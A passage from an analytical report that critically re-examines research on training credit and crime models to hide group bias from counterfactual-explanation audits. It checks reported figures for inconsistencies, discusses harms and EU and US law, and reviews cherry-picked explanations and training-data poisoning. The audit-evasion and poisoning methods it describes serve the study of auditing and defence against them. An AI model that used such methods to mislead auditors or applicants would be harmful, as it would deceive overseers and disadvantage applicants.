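The cost reduction is the cost of recourse without δ divided by the cost with δ, both on the same manipulated model. It can therefore be large because the cost with δ is low or because the manipulation raised the cost without δ. An appendix by Slack and colleagues lists costs for an unmodified model, which helps separate these two effects. The last column below is the non-protected group's cost on the unmodified model divided by its cost with δ on the manipulated one.

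| Search | Non-protected, unmodified model | Non-protected, manipulated model | The same with δ | Stated reduction | Reduction from unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 19.11 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× | 10.9× |
| Sparse Wachter | 27.33 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× | 1.2× |
| Prototype-guided | 19.21 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× | 2.3× |
| DiCE | 11.90 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× | 1.2× |

With the Wachter search, manipulating the model nearly doubles the ordinary recourse cost for non-protected communities and raises it from 22.70 to 35.68 for protected ones. Adding δ still has a large effect, reducing the non-protected communities' cost by a factor of about 11 compared with the unmodified model. For the sparse variant and DiCE, though, most of the stated reduction comes from making ordinary recourse harder. With δ, the non-protected communities' cost is only 17% to 20% lower than on the unmodified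 model.

The stated reduction is the relevant ratio for an auditor, because it compares the costs she measures with those the owner can offer on the same model. The last column shows how much the favoured group gains from the manipulation.

On the unmodified model, all four search methods find counterfactuals that are farther away for the protected group than for the non-protected group, by 3.59, 3.42, 3.84 and 24.41. Manipulation reduces all four disparities, but the sparse variant's falls only from 3.42 to 2.12. With DiCE, the disparity shrinks mainly because the non-protected group's ordinary distance to a counterfactual rises from 11.90 to 42.63, while the protected group's rises less, from 36.31 to 49.62.

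Slack and colleagues also added δ to the data before searching on the unmodified model. The non-protected group's recourse cost rose slightly with three of the searches (from 19.11 to 21.39 with Wachter, for example) and fell from 11.90 to 11.50 with DiCE. So these perturbations don't lower recourse cost on just any model trained on this data.

This control is weaker than it looks because δ was learned together with a different network. A harder test would train a network normally, freeze it, and then learn the best δ for it. Research on adversarial perturbations suggests that an effective δ might well exist for at least some of the refused cases. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from the altered objective and how much an owner could get from an ordinary network.

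Training time is another problem. The unmodified network had 50 training steps, while the manipulated ones had 10,000 plus 15, according to the proceedings. A network trained for much longer on the same 1,600 communities may well end up with more extreme scores and a more irregular boundary, and both can change where a search stops. Longer training alone could therefore explain some of the rise in ordinary costs. A network trained for 10,000 steps with the ordinary objective would have separated the two causes, but Slack and colleagues don't report one. The figure of 11 is thus a fairer estimate than 20, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the altered objective.

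### Accuracy and the size of the perturbation

| Search the owner trains against | Accuracy, Communities and Crime | Accuracy, German Credit | Size of δ, Communities and Crime | Size of δ, German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified) | 81.2% | 71.1% | – | – |
| Wachter | 80.9% | 72.0% | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Sparse Wachter | 77.9% | 70.5% | 0.46 | 2.50 |
| Prototype-guided | 79.2% | 69.0% | 0.46 | 2.21 |
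| DiCE | 81.1% | 71.2% | 1.73 | 0.09 |

In their introduction, Slack and colleagues claim these results "without any accuracy loss". That fits the Wachter and DiCE models, but on Communities and Crime the sparse Wachter model is 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the unmodified model, and the prototype-guided model is 2 points less accurate. Slack and colleagues also understate the loss in the workshop paper, where they put all four Communities and Crime models within 1% of the baseline despite presenting the same cost table.

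The 3.3-point difference in accuracy is about 13 of the roughly 400 test communities. A single accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 2 points on a test set this size, so the difference could be partly chance. Repeated runs would show whether it is, but the table gives only one figure per model.

The German Credit accuracies are even less informative. Of the 1,000 applicants in the public file, 700 are good risks, so approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time. The unmodified network is only 71.1% accurate. It has learned so little about who repays that the manipulation could hardly make it much worse, so the small differences in this column don't show that the manipulation would be harmless to a useful credit model.

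The size of δ in the table is the sum of its absolute entries, in standard deviations. For the Wachter search on Communities and Crime, δ totals 0.80 over 99 features, an average of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per feature. For the sparse variant on German Credit, it totals 2.50 over only 7 features, an average of 0.36 per feature. If ages have a standard deviation of 11 years, a shift of 0.36 is about four years. That is hard to call a slight perturbation, and the prototype-guided δ of 2.21 is nearly as large. The two models with a δ of 0.09 are much closer to having a slight perturbation.

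Comparing the size of δ with the cost of recourse also gives some idea of where the shifted searches end. The objective trains the model to approve x + δ, and if the model does, a search from there should hardly move. This training seems to have worked for the Wachter search on Communities and Crime, where the average cost with δ is 1.76 and the size of δ is 0.80. The cost would be somewhat larger than 0.80 even if no search moved, because the Wachter distance divides by the MAD, which is usually smaller than the standard deviation.

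In the sparse variant, by contrast, many searches must have gone well beyond x + δ. Stopping there would have kept the cost to at most 0.46 + 0.46², or about 0.67, but the actual average is 22.59. For those communities, adding δ was not enough to gain approval, and at most it led the search to a better local minimum. This may be why the reduction is 2.3 rather than 20.

### Inconsistent figures on German Credit

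Several of the stated figures for German Credit don't follow from the costs beside them, so these results need more careful reading. The two recalculated columns below use only the group costs in the same row.

| Search | Protected | Non-protected | Stated disparity | Recalculated | Non-protected with δ | Stated reduction | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 5.65 | 5.08 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 3.16 | 1.8× | 1.6× |
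| Sparse Wachter | 8.35 | 8.59 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 4.12 | 2.0× | 2.1× |
| Prototype-guided | 10.51 | 13.98 | 0.06 | 3.47 | 4.69 | 2.2× | 3.0× |
| DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.38 | 2.0× | 2.0× |

The prototype-guided row has the worst mismatch, since costs of 10.51 and 13.98 can't have a disparity of 0.06. Averaging over several runs wouldn't explain this, because the average disparity can't be smaller than the difference between the average costs. A misprint is more likely, as a non-protected cost of about 10.5 instead of 13.98 would make both the stated disparity and reduction correct. In the Wachter row, 0.75 may be 0.57 with its digits swapped, but the reduction would still be 1.6 instead of 1.8.

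The proceedings and the preprint contain the same figures, so the inconsistency isn't a copying error in one of them. It matters most for the prototype-guided model. If the disparity is 0.06, the model hides its bias almost perfectly, but if it is 3.47, an auditor would see a gap of a third, with men worse off. This report doesn't rely on the prototype-guided row or on the Wachter disparity. The sparse Wachter and DiCE rows are consistent apart from rounding, and both show a reduction of about two.

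The figures for the unmodified model on this data set have similar problems. Slack and colleagues give disparities of 1.94, 2.45 and 1.39 for the first three searches, but the costs in the same table imply 1.49, 0.75 and 1.93. Only the DiCE figures agree, and they are surprising. On the unmodified model, the average DiCE cost is 39.28 for women and 54.26 for men, so men need larger changes. On the manipulated model, the costs are 6.31 and 6.81. Manipulation therefore reduced the average cost for both groups by a factor of six to eight, even without δ, whereas on Communities and Crime it raised the DiCE cost.

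The altered objective allows both outcomes because it has no term that directly rewards recourse that requires large changes. The DiCE search may also have worked badly on a network trained for only 50 steps. Either way, the comparison with an unmodified model on German Credit is too unstable to support an estimate like the one for Communities and Crime.

### A larger data set and categorical features

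The many searches in the second stage of training could make the attack impractical on bigger data sets. Slack and colleagues tested this on Adult, a census data set with 33,000 rows, using DiCE and searching over only the numerical features. The searches for different people are independent, so they can run in parallel. All the experiments ran on a machine with a single graphics card.

The manipulation also worked on Adult. Adding δ cut the non-protected group's average cost from 18.26 to 8.56, a factor of 2.13. Without δ, the protected group's cost was 21.65, so the visible disparity was 3.39, or 16% of the protected group's cost. The model's accuracy was 80.4%, and the size of δ was 1.49. Slack and colleagues give no costs or accuracy for an unmodified model on Adult, so this run shows that the attack is feasible at that scale but not how it affects costs or accuracy.

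In the main experiments, neither δ nor the search changes categorical features, such as the purpose of a loan, because these features have no values between categories. Slack and colleagues also ran a test on German Credit in which the prototype-guided search and DiCE could change them. They either restricted δ to the numerical features or included the categorical ones and rounded those entries to 0 or 1.

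| Search and treatment of δ | Non-protected | Non-protected with δ | Stated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype-guided, numerical δ | 4.19 | 1.83 | 2.3× |
| Prototype-guided, rounded δ | 7.17 | 7.82 | 0.92× |
| DiCE, numerical δ | 5.87 | 3.77 | 1.5× |
| DiCE, rounded δ | 5.87 | 3.77 | 1.5× |

Slack and colleagues count three successes out of four, but the two DiCE results match in every number, including accuracy and the size of δ. Perhaps rounding set all the categorical entries to zero, so that both runs used the same perturbation, or someone copied a column. Either way, that leaves two successes in three distinct tests.

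Rounding turns a categorical entry of δ into either no change or a complete change of category, so the owner can no longer fine-tune it. In the prototype-guided run, recourse required slightly larger changes with the rounded δ. None of these runs gives a clear example of a perturbation that uses categorical features successfully. The successful runs show only that the counterfactual search can include such features without stopping the attack, as long as δ changes only numerical features.

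### Are the cheap counterfactuals realistic?

A model could make recourse easy by approving combinations of values that no real person has. To check for this, Slack and colleagues used the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. In the simplest version, they find the real case closest to the counterfactual among those that the model approves and whose recorded label is positive. They divide the distance between this case and the counterfactual by the distance between this case and its own nearest neighbour in the same group. If the result is above 1, they count the counterfactual as an outlier.

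Suppose a counterfactual is 0.6 away from the closest approved applicant. If that applicant's nearest approved neighbour is 0.5 away, the factor is 1.2 and the counterfactual is an outlier. If the neighbour is 1.5 away, the factor is 0.4 and the counterfactual is not an outlier. Because the result depends on how crowded the neighbourhood is, the plots show the share of outliers for different numbers of neighbours, up to 10.

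The counterfactuals that the search found with δ had the lowest share of outliers, and plots for other searches and data sets show the same pattern. Slack and colleagues contradict themselves about the counterfactuals found for the manipulated model without δ. In the main text, they write that the manipulated models' counterfactuals look more like real data than the unmodified model's. In the caption to the plots, they write that those found without δ are slightly less realistic than the unmodified model's, and that only those found with δ are more realistic. The main text is correct if it also refers to the counterfactuals found with δ.

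This means that an auditor who somehow obtained the closer counterfactuals could not dismiss them as obvious outliers. This is roughly what one would expect, because a counterfactual close to one real person is usually close to others too, while a search that goes twenty times as far has many more chances to end up far from any real person.

The test doesn't show that anyone could make the recommended changes, since a point can lie near approved applicants even if reaching it means becoming younger. Nor does it show that approval there is justified, because the counterfactual may also lie close to many people whom the model rightly refuses, and the formula leaves them out. Under the one-neighbour formula, every real approved case in the reference data has a factor of at least 1, because its closest neighbour can't be further from its own nearest case than from this one. The share of outliers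 among the counterfactuals would therefore be easier to interpret alongside the share among real approved people, which Slack and colleagues don't report.

### Replication and transfer

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have been published. The evidence for this attack therefore comes from one research group, which used two small data sets in the main tests and a larger one in a single run. Replication is more desirable than usual because the figures are inconsistent and the training is described in two different ways. A replication would need several random starts for each model and an ordinary network trained for equally long, with its own separately learned δ.

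No one seems to have published a test of whether the manipulation transfers to a search that the owner did not train against. Slack and colleagues left this question open, though they could have tested it without training any new models. Each data set has four manipulated models and four searches, which makes 16 combinations. Their tables include only the 4 in which the auditor uses the search that the owner prepared for.

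The manipulation should partly transfer to other search methods. If the model approves x + δ, almost any search that starts there should return something nearby, so adding δ should still produce recourse that requires only small changes. Hiding the manipulation is more fragile, because the second stage of training does that for only one objective and one set of local minima. With another search, the owner might still be able to offer easier recourse by adding δ, but the groups might no longer need similar-sized changes without it. An audit with a second search could then reveal a disparity even if the auditor doesn't know δ.

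Larger models are also untested. The biggest network in the experiments has about 300 units per layer, which is small by current standards, although a credit model with a few dozen inputs may not need to be bigger.

For lending, the more important gap is probably the lack of tests on decision trees and rule lists. Slack and colleagues note that institutions often use models other than neural networks for high-stakes decisions, and they suggest testing these two in future work. Their training method doesn't carry over directly. A decision tree gives the same score to everyone between two thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based search no direction to move in. The derivative that guides the second stage of training would be useless for the same reason. An owner could still build a tree with small regions where it approves applicants by other means, but the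 auditor would probably use a search designed for trees, and whether the owner could prevent that search from finding those regions is an open question.

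## What does the manipulation hide, and whom does it harm?

The manipulation may change a model's decisions as well as its explanations. Most of the manipulated models are about as accurate as the unmodified ones, but that doesn't show that they make the same decisions, because two models can be right equally often about different people.

On Communities and Crime, the unmodified model gets 18.8% of the test cases wrong, and the model trained against the Wachter search gets 19.1% wrong. Because there are only two possible decisions, the models' decisions differ wherever exactly one model is wrong. They differ on 0.3% of the test communities (about one) if the errors overlap as much as possible, and on 37.9% (about 150) if the errors don't overlap at all. Slack and colleagues don't report the actual number, although they would only have to compare the two models' outputs case by case.

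Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) discuss this as multiplicity in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, meaning that equally good models can behave differently. An honest lender who retrains a model will therefore probably change some decisions too, so a few changed decisions would not indicate manipulation.

The altered objective is also designed to change some decisions. It trains the model to approve x + δ for refused people in the non-protected group, and a real applicant could have exactly those data. In the example where δ adds half a year to a man's age, the model should refuse him but approve someone who is six months older and otherwise identical. With 99 features, hardly any real community will match a shifted point, so such approvals would barely affect the test results. A lender with millions of customers and a few dozen features might have more of them. Most decisions probably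 stay the same, but nobody has counted how many change.

### True statements, wrong conclusions

The manipulation mainly hides where the decision boundary runs near refused applicants. An explanation shows an applicant one set of changes that would get her approved, but she can't tell from it whether much smaller changes would also be enough.

Each explanation is still valid, so an auditor who checked every one with a query would find none that were false. But readers will wrongly assume that the explanation gives the smallest change that would work. When a bank writes that £45,000 would have been enough, most applicants will take that as the least they need. They have some reason to, since researchers usually describe counterfactual explanations as a search for the smallest change.

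A hill-climbing search can also return a needlessly distant counterfactual on an ordinary model, but the lender usually doesn't know that a closer one exists. The owner of a manipulated model has δ and can use it to find the closer one for a favoured applicant at any time.

### Does the model discriminate, or its owner?

Slack and colleagues conclude that the model discriminates between the sexes because men need only small changes to reverse a refusal once δ is added to their data. But they apply δ only to the non-protected group, both in the training objective and in the results tables. They don't report what happens when the search for a refused woman starts from her data plus δ, and the kind of unfairness depends on that result.

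Suppose δ does nothing for women. Approved points then lie close to refused men and far from refused women, so the model itself favours men. A man who made the small change would get his loan even if nobody had told him about it. A refused woman's explanation may be accurate, because the distant counterfactual may really be her nearest. But the explanations that the auditor sees for men are misleading. They exaggerate how much men have to change, which makes the averages for men and women look equal.

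If δ helps women just as much, refused women also have approved points close by, and the unfairness lies in the owner's choice of whose data to shift. The misleading explanations are the ones women receive, which describe large changes when small ones would have been enough for approval. The owner could end this by adding δ to everyone's data before the search, without retraining the model.

The one-feature model from earlier can only be of this kind. Its only input is one number, so a woman at 0 has the same pocket of approval at 0.4 as the man. To open a pocket only for men, a model needs inputs that distinguish the groups, either group membership itself or features correlated with it. The inputs of Communities and Crime include demographic information, so a network trained on them could do this.

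The objective has no term for protected people with δ added, so it is only weak evidence of how the model treats them. The perturbation worked on non-protected communities outside the training data, which suggests that the network learned something more general than a list of exceptions, and this may carry over to protected communities that resemble them. However, the accuracy term trains the model to refuse high-risk cases in both groups, and only the non-protected group has a term that pushes the shifted points towards approval. It seems likely that δ has some of the same effect for protected communities, but how much is a guess.

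One measurement would go most of the way towards an answer:

E_pr[d(x, A(x + δ))]

Running more searches on the existing models, with no new training, would give the average cost for refused members of the protected group when the search starts from their data shifted by δ. For the Wachter search on Communities and Crime, the non-protected group's average with δ is 1.76. If the protected group's average with δ were also near 2, δ would help both groups, and the owner's selective use of it would explain the difference in treatment. If it stayed near 35.68, the protected group's average without δ, this particular shift would not help protected communities.

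Even then, a different shift might work for the protected group, since the owner fitted δ to the other group. A researcher could check by freezing the model and learning a separate perturbation for the protected group. If the network is small enough, an exact solver would be better, because it could compare the two groups' nearest counterfactuals without depending on where a search starts.

### Two refused applicants

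The applicant from the first example earns £30,000 and has been in her job for 2 years. Suppose a man with identical figures applies to the same bank, and the bank refuses both. The model would approve either of them if they earned £45,000. It also approves applicants in a small region around £32,000 and 3 years in the job.

The bank runs the search on the woman's data as they are, and her letter says that a raise to £45,000 would have been enough. Before it runs the search for the man, the bank adds a δ of £2,000 and one year to his data, a large shift chosen for round numbers. The search then starts inside the pocket and stays there, so his letter says that £32,000 and a third year in his job would have been enough. Measured by MAD distance, his recourse is less than a third the size of hers.

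Suppose both stay in their current jobs and get a £2,000 raise each year. He meets the condition in his letter after one year, applies again and gets the loan. She passes £45,000 with her eighth raise. If she borrows £5,000 from another lender in the meantime, at 25% a year instead of the bank's 10%, she pays an extra £750 in interest each year. She could also retrain for a better-paid job, but that costs money too, and she would lose her years of service.

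After one year, she also earns £32,000 and has 3 years in the job. If the pocket is open to women, the bank would approve her now, but she doesn't apply because she thinks she is still £13,000 short. If the pocket is open only to men, the bank would reject her, and her letter was accurate. She can't tell which is true without applying again.

Following the advice wouldn't tell her much either, because approval at £45,000 would show only that the income was enough, even though it would make the letter look like good advice. The man has even less reason to be suspicious. The two could compare their letters, but applicants with identical files rarely meet. If their files differed slightly, the bank could truthfully reply that searches often return different counterfactuals for similar people.

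Her longer route is also riskier. Ganesh and colleagues point out that even raising a credit score by 50 points can take months, and the lender may have updated the model by the time the person applies again. She may reach £45,000 after eight years and find that a new model rejects people with that income, while the man needed the old model to stay in use for only one year.

The short route may not be good for the man either. The model approves people in the pocket partly because the owner wanted recourse to be easy there. The pocket contains hardly anyone, so test accuracy is weak evidence that those approvals are sound. If he can't afford the loan, he ends up in debt and the bank loses money.

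### How large is the harm?

The cost reduction measures what δ does for the favoured group. The owner doesn't use δ for protected people, so the harm to them is better measured by the change in their ordinary cost when the manipulated model replaces the unmodified one. On Communities and Crime, that cost rises by 57% with the Wachter search, 76% with the sparse variant and 37% with DiCE, but falls by 3% with the prototype-guided search.

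On German Credit, where the figures are less reliable, it rises by 5% with the Wachter search and falls with the other three. A woman could therefore need smaller changes to reverse her decision than under the old model and still be much worse off than the men.

This relative harm appears when the protected group's ordinary cost is compared to the non-protected group's cost with δ, since these are the costs of the recourse the owner would offer each group. For the Wachter search on Communities and Crime, this gap is 33.9, whereas the auditor measures 0.37 and the gap on the unmodified model was 3.59. The gaps for the sparse variant, the prototype-guided search and DiCE are 31.6, 13.9 and 40.1, also larger than on the unmodified model. The manipulation therefore makes the advice to the two groups less equal while reducing the disparity that the auditor measures.

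These numbers are all distances, so a 57% rise doesn't mean that a town has to work 57% harder or spend 57% more. Each average covers only the people whom that model refuses, and the two models may refuse different people. If the manipulated model approved a few borderline cases that the unmodified one refused, the average for the remaining cases would go up without anyone's recourse becoming longer. A better comparison would use only the people whom both models refuse. Longer training may also account for part of the rise.

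### Would a needlessly costly explanation be lawful?

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The agency told her little more than her score and that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

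The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but the national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a description of a counterfactual explanation.

The judgment doesn't discuss whether the variation has to be the smallest one. Read literally, it would probably allow the letter about £45,000, since the letter names a variation and the different result. But the word "extent" suggests that the person should learn roughly how far her data were from approval, and the letter misleads her about that if a smaller change would have been enough. The letter also conflicts with the main purpose of the right, which according to the CJEU is to enable people to express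 their point of view and contest the decision. A woman who knows that £2,000 and one more year would have changed the result can argue that her case was borderline, but the letter makes it look as if she wasn't close.

It is less clear that the bank would have to disclose δ. The model scores the applicant's real data, and the bank uses δ only afterwards, when it searches for advice to give, so a complete account of the score could leave δ out. The GDPR's wider right of access might cover δ, because it should allow people to check that a company processes their data lawfully, and choosing where to start a search based on someone's sex is a use of personal data. But the applicant would first have to suspect that something like δ exists. If the bank claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how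 much the applicant may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is a weaker basis for objecting to the £45,000 letter because it doesn't require the bank to describe any route to approval. The duty also falls on the deployer, here the bank. If a software vendor trained the manipulated model, the bank might pass on its explanations in good faith. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR may take precedence in many credit cases.

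According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk. It didn't amend Article 86, but the delay probably leaves that article with little to apply to until then. If a high-risk system is already in use by that date, the amended Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private bank that introduced a manipulated model in early 2027 and didn't significantly change its design might therefore never owe anyone an explanation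 under Article 86.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender who refuses credit to send an adverse action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant that she can request them. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. A notice that gives only insufficient income as the reason can therefore be enough. The rule doesn't require a counterfactual, let alone a minimal one.

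A US lender could still get into trouble by using the search to choose the reasons. On a manipulated model, the search from the applicant's data may end at a point where only her income differs, even though a closer approved point differs in her years in the job. If the lender then lists income as the principal reason, it does so because of where the search stopped, and income may not be what weighed most in the decision.

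All three duties concern what a lender tells one person, but the manipulation shows up only when people are compared. Discrimination law fits it better. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination, including by sex, in any aspect of a credit transaction. A lender who deliberately gave men the shorter route would probably violate it, though whether anyone could prove this depends on what an auditor can access.

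### Has anyone done this?

Slack and colleagues simulated both the model owner and the auditor, and don't document a case in a deployed system. It is not known whether any lender or public body has trained a model this way. Complaints from applicants would be unlikely to expose such a model, because the explanations they received would be true statements about what it would approve. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

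The Dun & Bradstreet case shows that an explanation from a credit scorer in actual use can contradict the decision. According to the Austrian court that referred the case to the CJEU, there were clear indications that the information given to the customer was wrong, because it suggested that her credit standing was very good while the profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone had trained a model to mislead. The customer noticed the problem because the explanation contradicted the refusal, but a valid counterfactual from a manipulated model would not contradict anything she could see.

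## Can explanations mislead without a change to the training objective?

A lender can also mislead applicants with an ordinarily trained model. The bank's staff or a software setting determines which of the many valid counterfactuals goes into the letter. Someone could also tamper with the training records before an ordinary training run. Both methods take less skill than altering the objective. But nobody seems to have used either one against an auditor who runs the counterfactual search herself, as Slack and colleagues did with an altered objective.

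### Choosing among valid counterfactuals

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. A model has refused her a loan, and the bank has found five valid counterfactuals for her.

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
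| A | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| C | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The bank's policy is to send the explanation that changes the fewest features. That is A, in which she would have got the loan if she were a man with €3,000 more. This would be strong evidence of sex discrimination, so the bank sends C instead. (In the paper's text the provider picks D to avoid mentioning gender, which must be a slip, because D also changes gender.) C is true, and it may even be better advice, since she can get a permanent job more easily than she can change her gender, but it doesn't give her the evidence of discrimination that A would have.

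Hinns and colleagues call C cherry-picked. Under their definition, the provider ranks all the explanations that the models and search methods considered would return for this person, counting each random seed as a separate method. The ranking uses a criterion, here the number of changed features, and a fixed rule for ties. Any explanation other than the top one is cherry-picked. The definition assumes that the criterion is sound and that the provider fixed it independently of the results. Without these assumptions, no provider would count as cherry-picking, because even a bank that avoids mentioning gender is following a criterion.

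The condition is hard to enforce. After looking at the five candidates, the bank can announce that it measures closeness by Euclidean distance. It scales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the applicant and the candidates, and counts a change of gender or job type as 1. The distance is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025 for C and √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044 for A, so C ranks first. The margin is tiny, and the two would tie at 1.3 if the bank added up absolute differences instead. But Euclidean distance is a standard choice, so an auditor who sees only the announcement has little reason to object. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance because the bank omits the criterion it really used.

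A provider might choose explanations for profit as well as for concealment. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) considers a provider that favours explanations historically associated with expensive advertising keywords, even if acting on them takes a rejected job applicant more time and money. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) had already warned in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations which highlight a few features give decision makers unchecked power. Their warning covered both counterfactuals and the principal reasons that US lenders have to give.

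By the same definition, the owner of a manipulated model is also cherry-picking if δ works for women too. But with an ordinary model, nobody has made the auditor's own search miss the better explanation.

### What an auditor would notice

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect a provider's selective choice of explanations, using the Adult data, a random forest and the random version of DiCE. This version replaces one feature with another person's value from the training data, then tries more features at a time, and returns the first valid counterfactual it finds. Ten seeds gave the provider ten explanations per person to choose from, and it secretly avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code, the model, the seeds and the stated criterion, which is close to the most access an auditor could expect.

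When the provider claimed to send the closest explanation by Euclidean distance, the auditor could rerun the procedure and find closer ones. When it claimed to send the one with the fewest changed features, she found no discrepancy in the first 10 test cases, but in 8 of the first 100 the provider had sent an explanation that changed more features than the best one available. The second claim is harder to check because the number of changed features is a small whole number, so the provider can often find an innocuous explanation that ties with the best one. Exact ties in distance are much rarer.

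The small sample may also partly explain why the 10 cases showed no discrepancies. If 8 of 100 cases have a discrepancy, a random sample of 10 misses all 8 about 42% of the time, compared with about 5% for a sample of 30. An auditor with this much access should check more cases.

An auditor's task is harder without the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran the search with 50 different seeds for the model and another 50 for the counterfactuals. For each seed, they ran it once with all features free to change and once with the sensitive ones fixed, which gave 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. This can happen because the search stops at the first valid counterfactual, and having fewer features to try can reduce the number of unnecessary changes it makes before then. An auditor who sees only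 one run therefore can't infer much from the average number of changed features.

However, these averages leave out the most telling information, which is how often the explanations change sex or marital status. Over 500 explanations, an unrestricted search of this kind would probably change them many times, while the restricted one never would. Hinns and colleagues compared the explanations on standard measures of quality and don't report this count. A bank could reply that it holds such features fixed because applicants can't reasonably change them, and holding them fixed is common in advice on recourse. If the bank announces this beforehand, it isn't cherry-picking, but its explanations can then never show that a decision depended on sex.

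Hinns and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect cherry-picking without some restriction on the models, the methods and the criterion. If every model and method is allowed, any explanation can be obtained from some combination of the two. To clear the provider, an auditor would have to show that none of these explanations is better than the one the provider gave, and no general procedure can do that when the criterion is also unrestricted.

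The proposition depends almost entirely on its premise, which covers every conceivable method and model. Those methods include programs that ignore the model, and those models include many that the bank never considered. Some conceivable model would approve the applicant who earns £30,000 at £30,001, so if the criterion were distance, almost any letter would count as cherry-picked. Auditors usually ask about one model and a handful of known searches. For one model and a fixed distance, an exact solver can sometimes prove that no closer counterfactual exists, and the proposition doesn't rule that out.

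Hinns and colleagues concede after the proof that detection isn't logically impossible, because computers have finite precision and the set of possible explanations is therefore countable and usually finite. Still, a single better explanation is enough to expose a provider, while clearing one may require checking every alternative.

If the bank claims to use a simple type of model, applicants can sometimes disprove the claim by comparing their letters. Suppose the claimed model is a linear scorecard, a type that retail banks have long used. The men learn that they needed an income above €50,000, and the women learn that they needed one below it. A scorecard that is linear in income and gender gives income a single weight, so more income either helps everybody or hurts everybody, and these letters can't all come from the model the bank describes. The applicants would know that the description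 was false, but not which explanations the bank had withheld.

Even fully rerunning the disclosed procedure shows only that the procedure could have produced the explanation. The provider may have tried other seeds, settings or methods without disclosing them. To limit the provider's choices in advance, Hinns and colleagues recommend that policy should dictate the seeds, that providers should state search budgets as a number of evaluations, and that each sector should agree on common methods, ranking criteria and rules about which features may change.

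### Poisoned training data

A bank can follow such rules honestly and still send distorted explanations if someone has tampered with its data. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds records to the training data but can't control the training. The attacker must be able to query a model for predictions and generate counterfactuals for it, but doesn't need to know its internals. The attacker tries to make recourse harder for one person, a subgroup or everyone.

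The simplest case is a model that gives each applicant the same decision as the most similar past case. Suppose the model uses one feature, with a refused case at 0 and an approved case at 4, so the boundary is at 2. If an attacker adds a false refused case at 2, the boundary moves to 3, and the person at 0 has to move 3 instead of 2 to reach it. Artelt and colleagues prove that for such models, adding one false record at the boundary point nearest to a person always increases the change that person needs, provided there is only one nearest point. They prove a similar result for a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary separates perfectly, where the attacker adds false refusals in the gap between the two classes.

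For other models, the attacker uses the same idea without a proof. The attacker picks people from the target group, preferring those close to the boundary, and uses DiCE to find three different counterfactuals for each. They then add records along the line from the person to each counterfactual and beyond it, and label these records as refused. For the applicant who would get her loan at £45,000, the records might be invented borrowers with slightly higher incomes who failed to repay. A model trained on the altered data then tends to refuse people there, and her nearest counterfactual moves further away.

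Artelt and colleagues tried this on German Credit, Communities and Crime, and the records of 442 diabetes patients, with linear classifiers, random forests and neural networks. They measured the effect with four explanation methods: DiCE, the prototype-guided search, a simple method that returns the nearest training case with the desired outcome, and FACE, which looks for a path to approval through realistic intermediate cases. The table shows the median increases in the size of the required changes for the neural networks when the attacker targeted everyone.

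| Search | Amount of poisoning | German Credit | Diabetes | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training case | 10% | 1.06 | 0.68 | 5.18 |
| DiCE | 10% | 1.93 | 0.66 | 6.65 |
| Prototype-guided | 20% | 0.38 | 1.24 | 9.04 |
| FACE | 40% | 2.36 | 1.60 | 11.81 |

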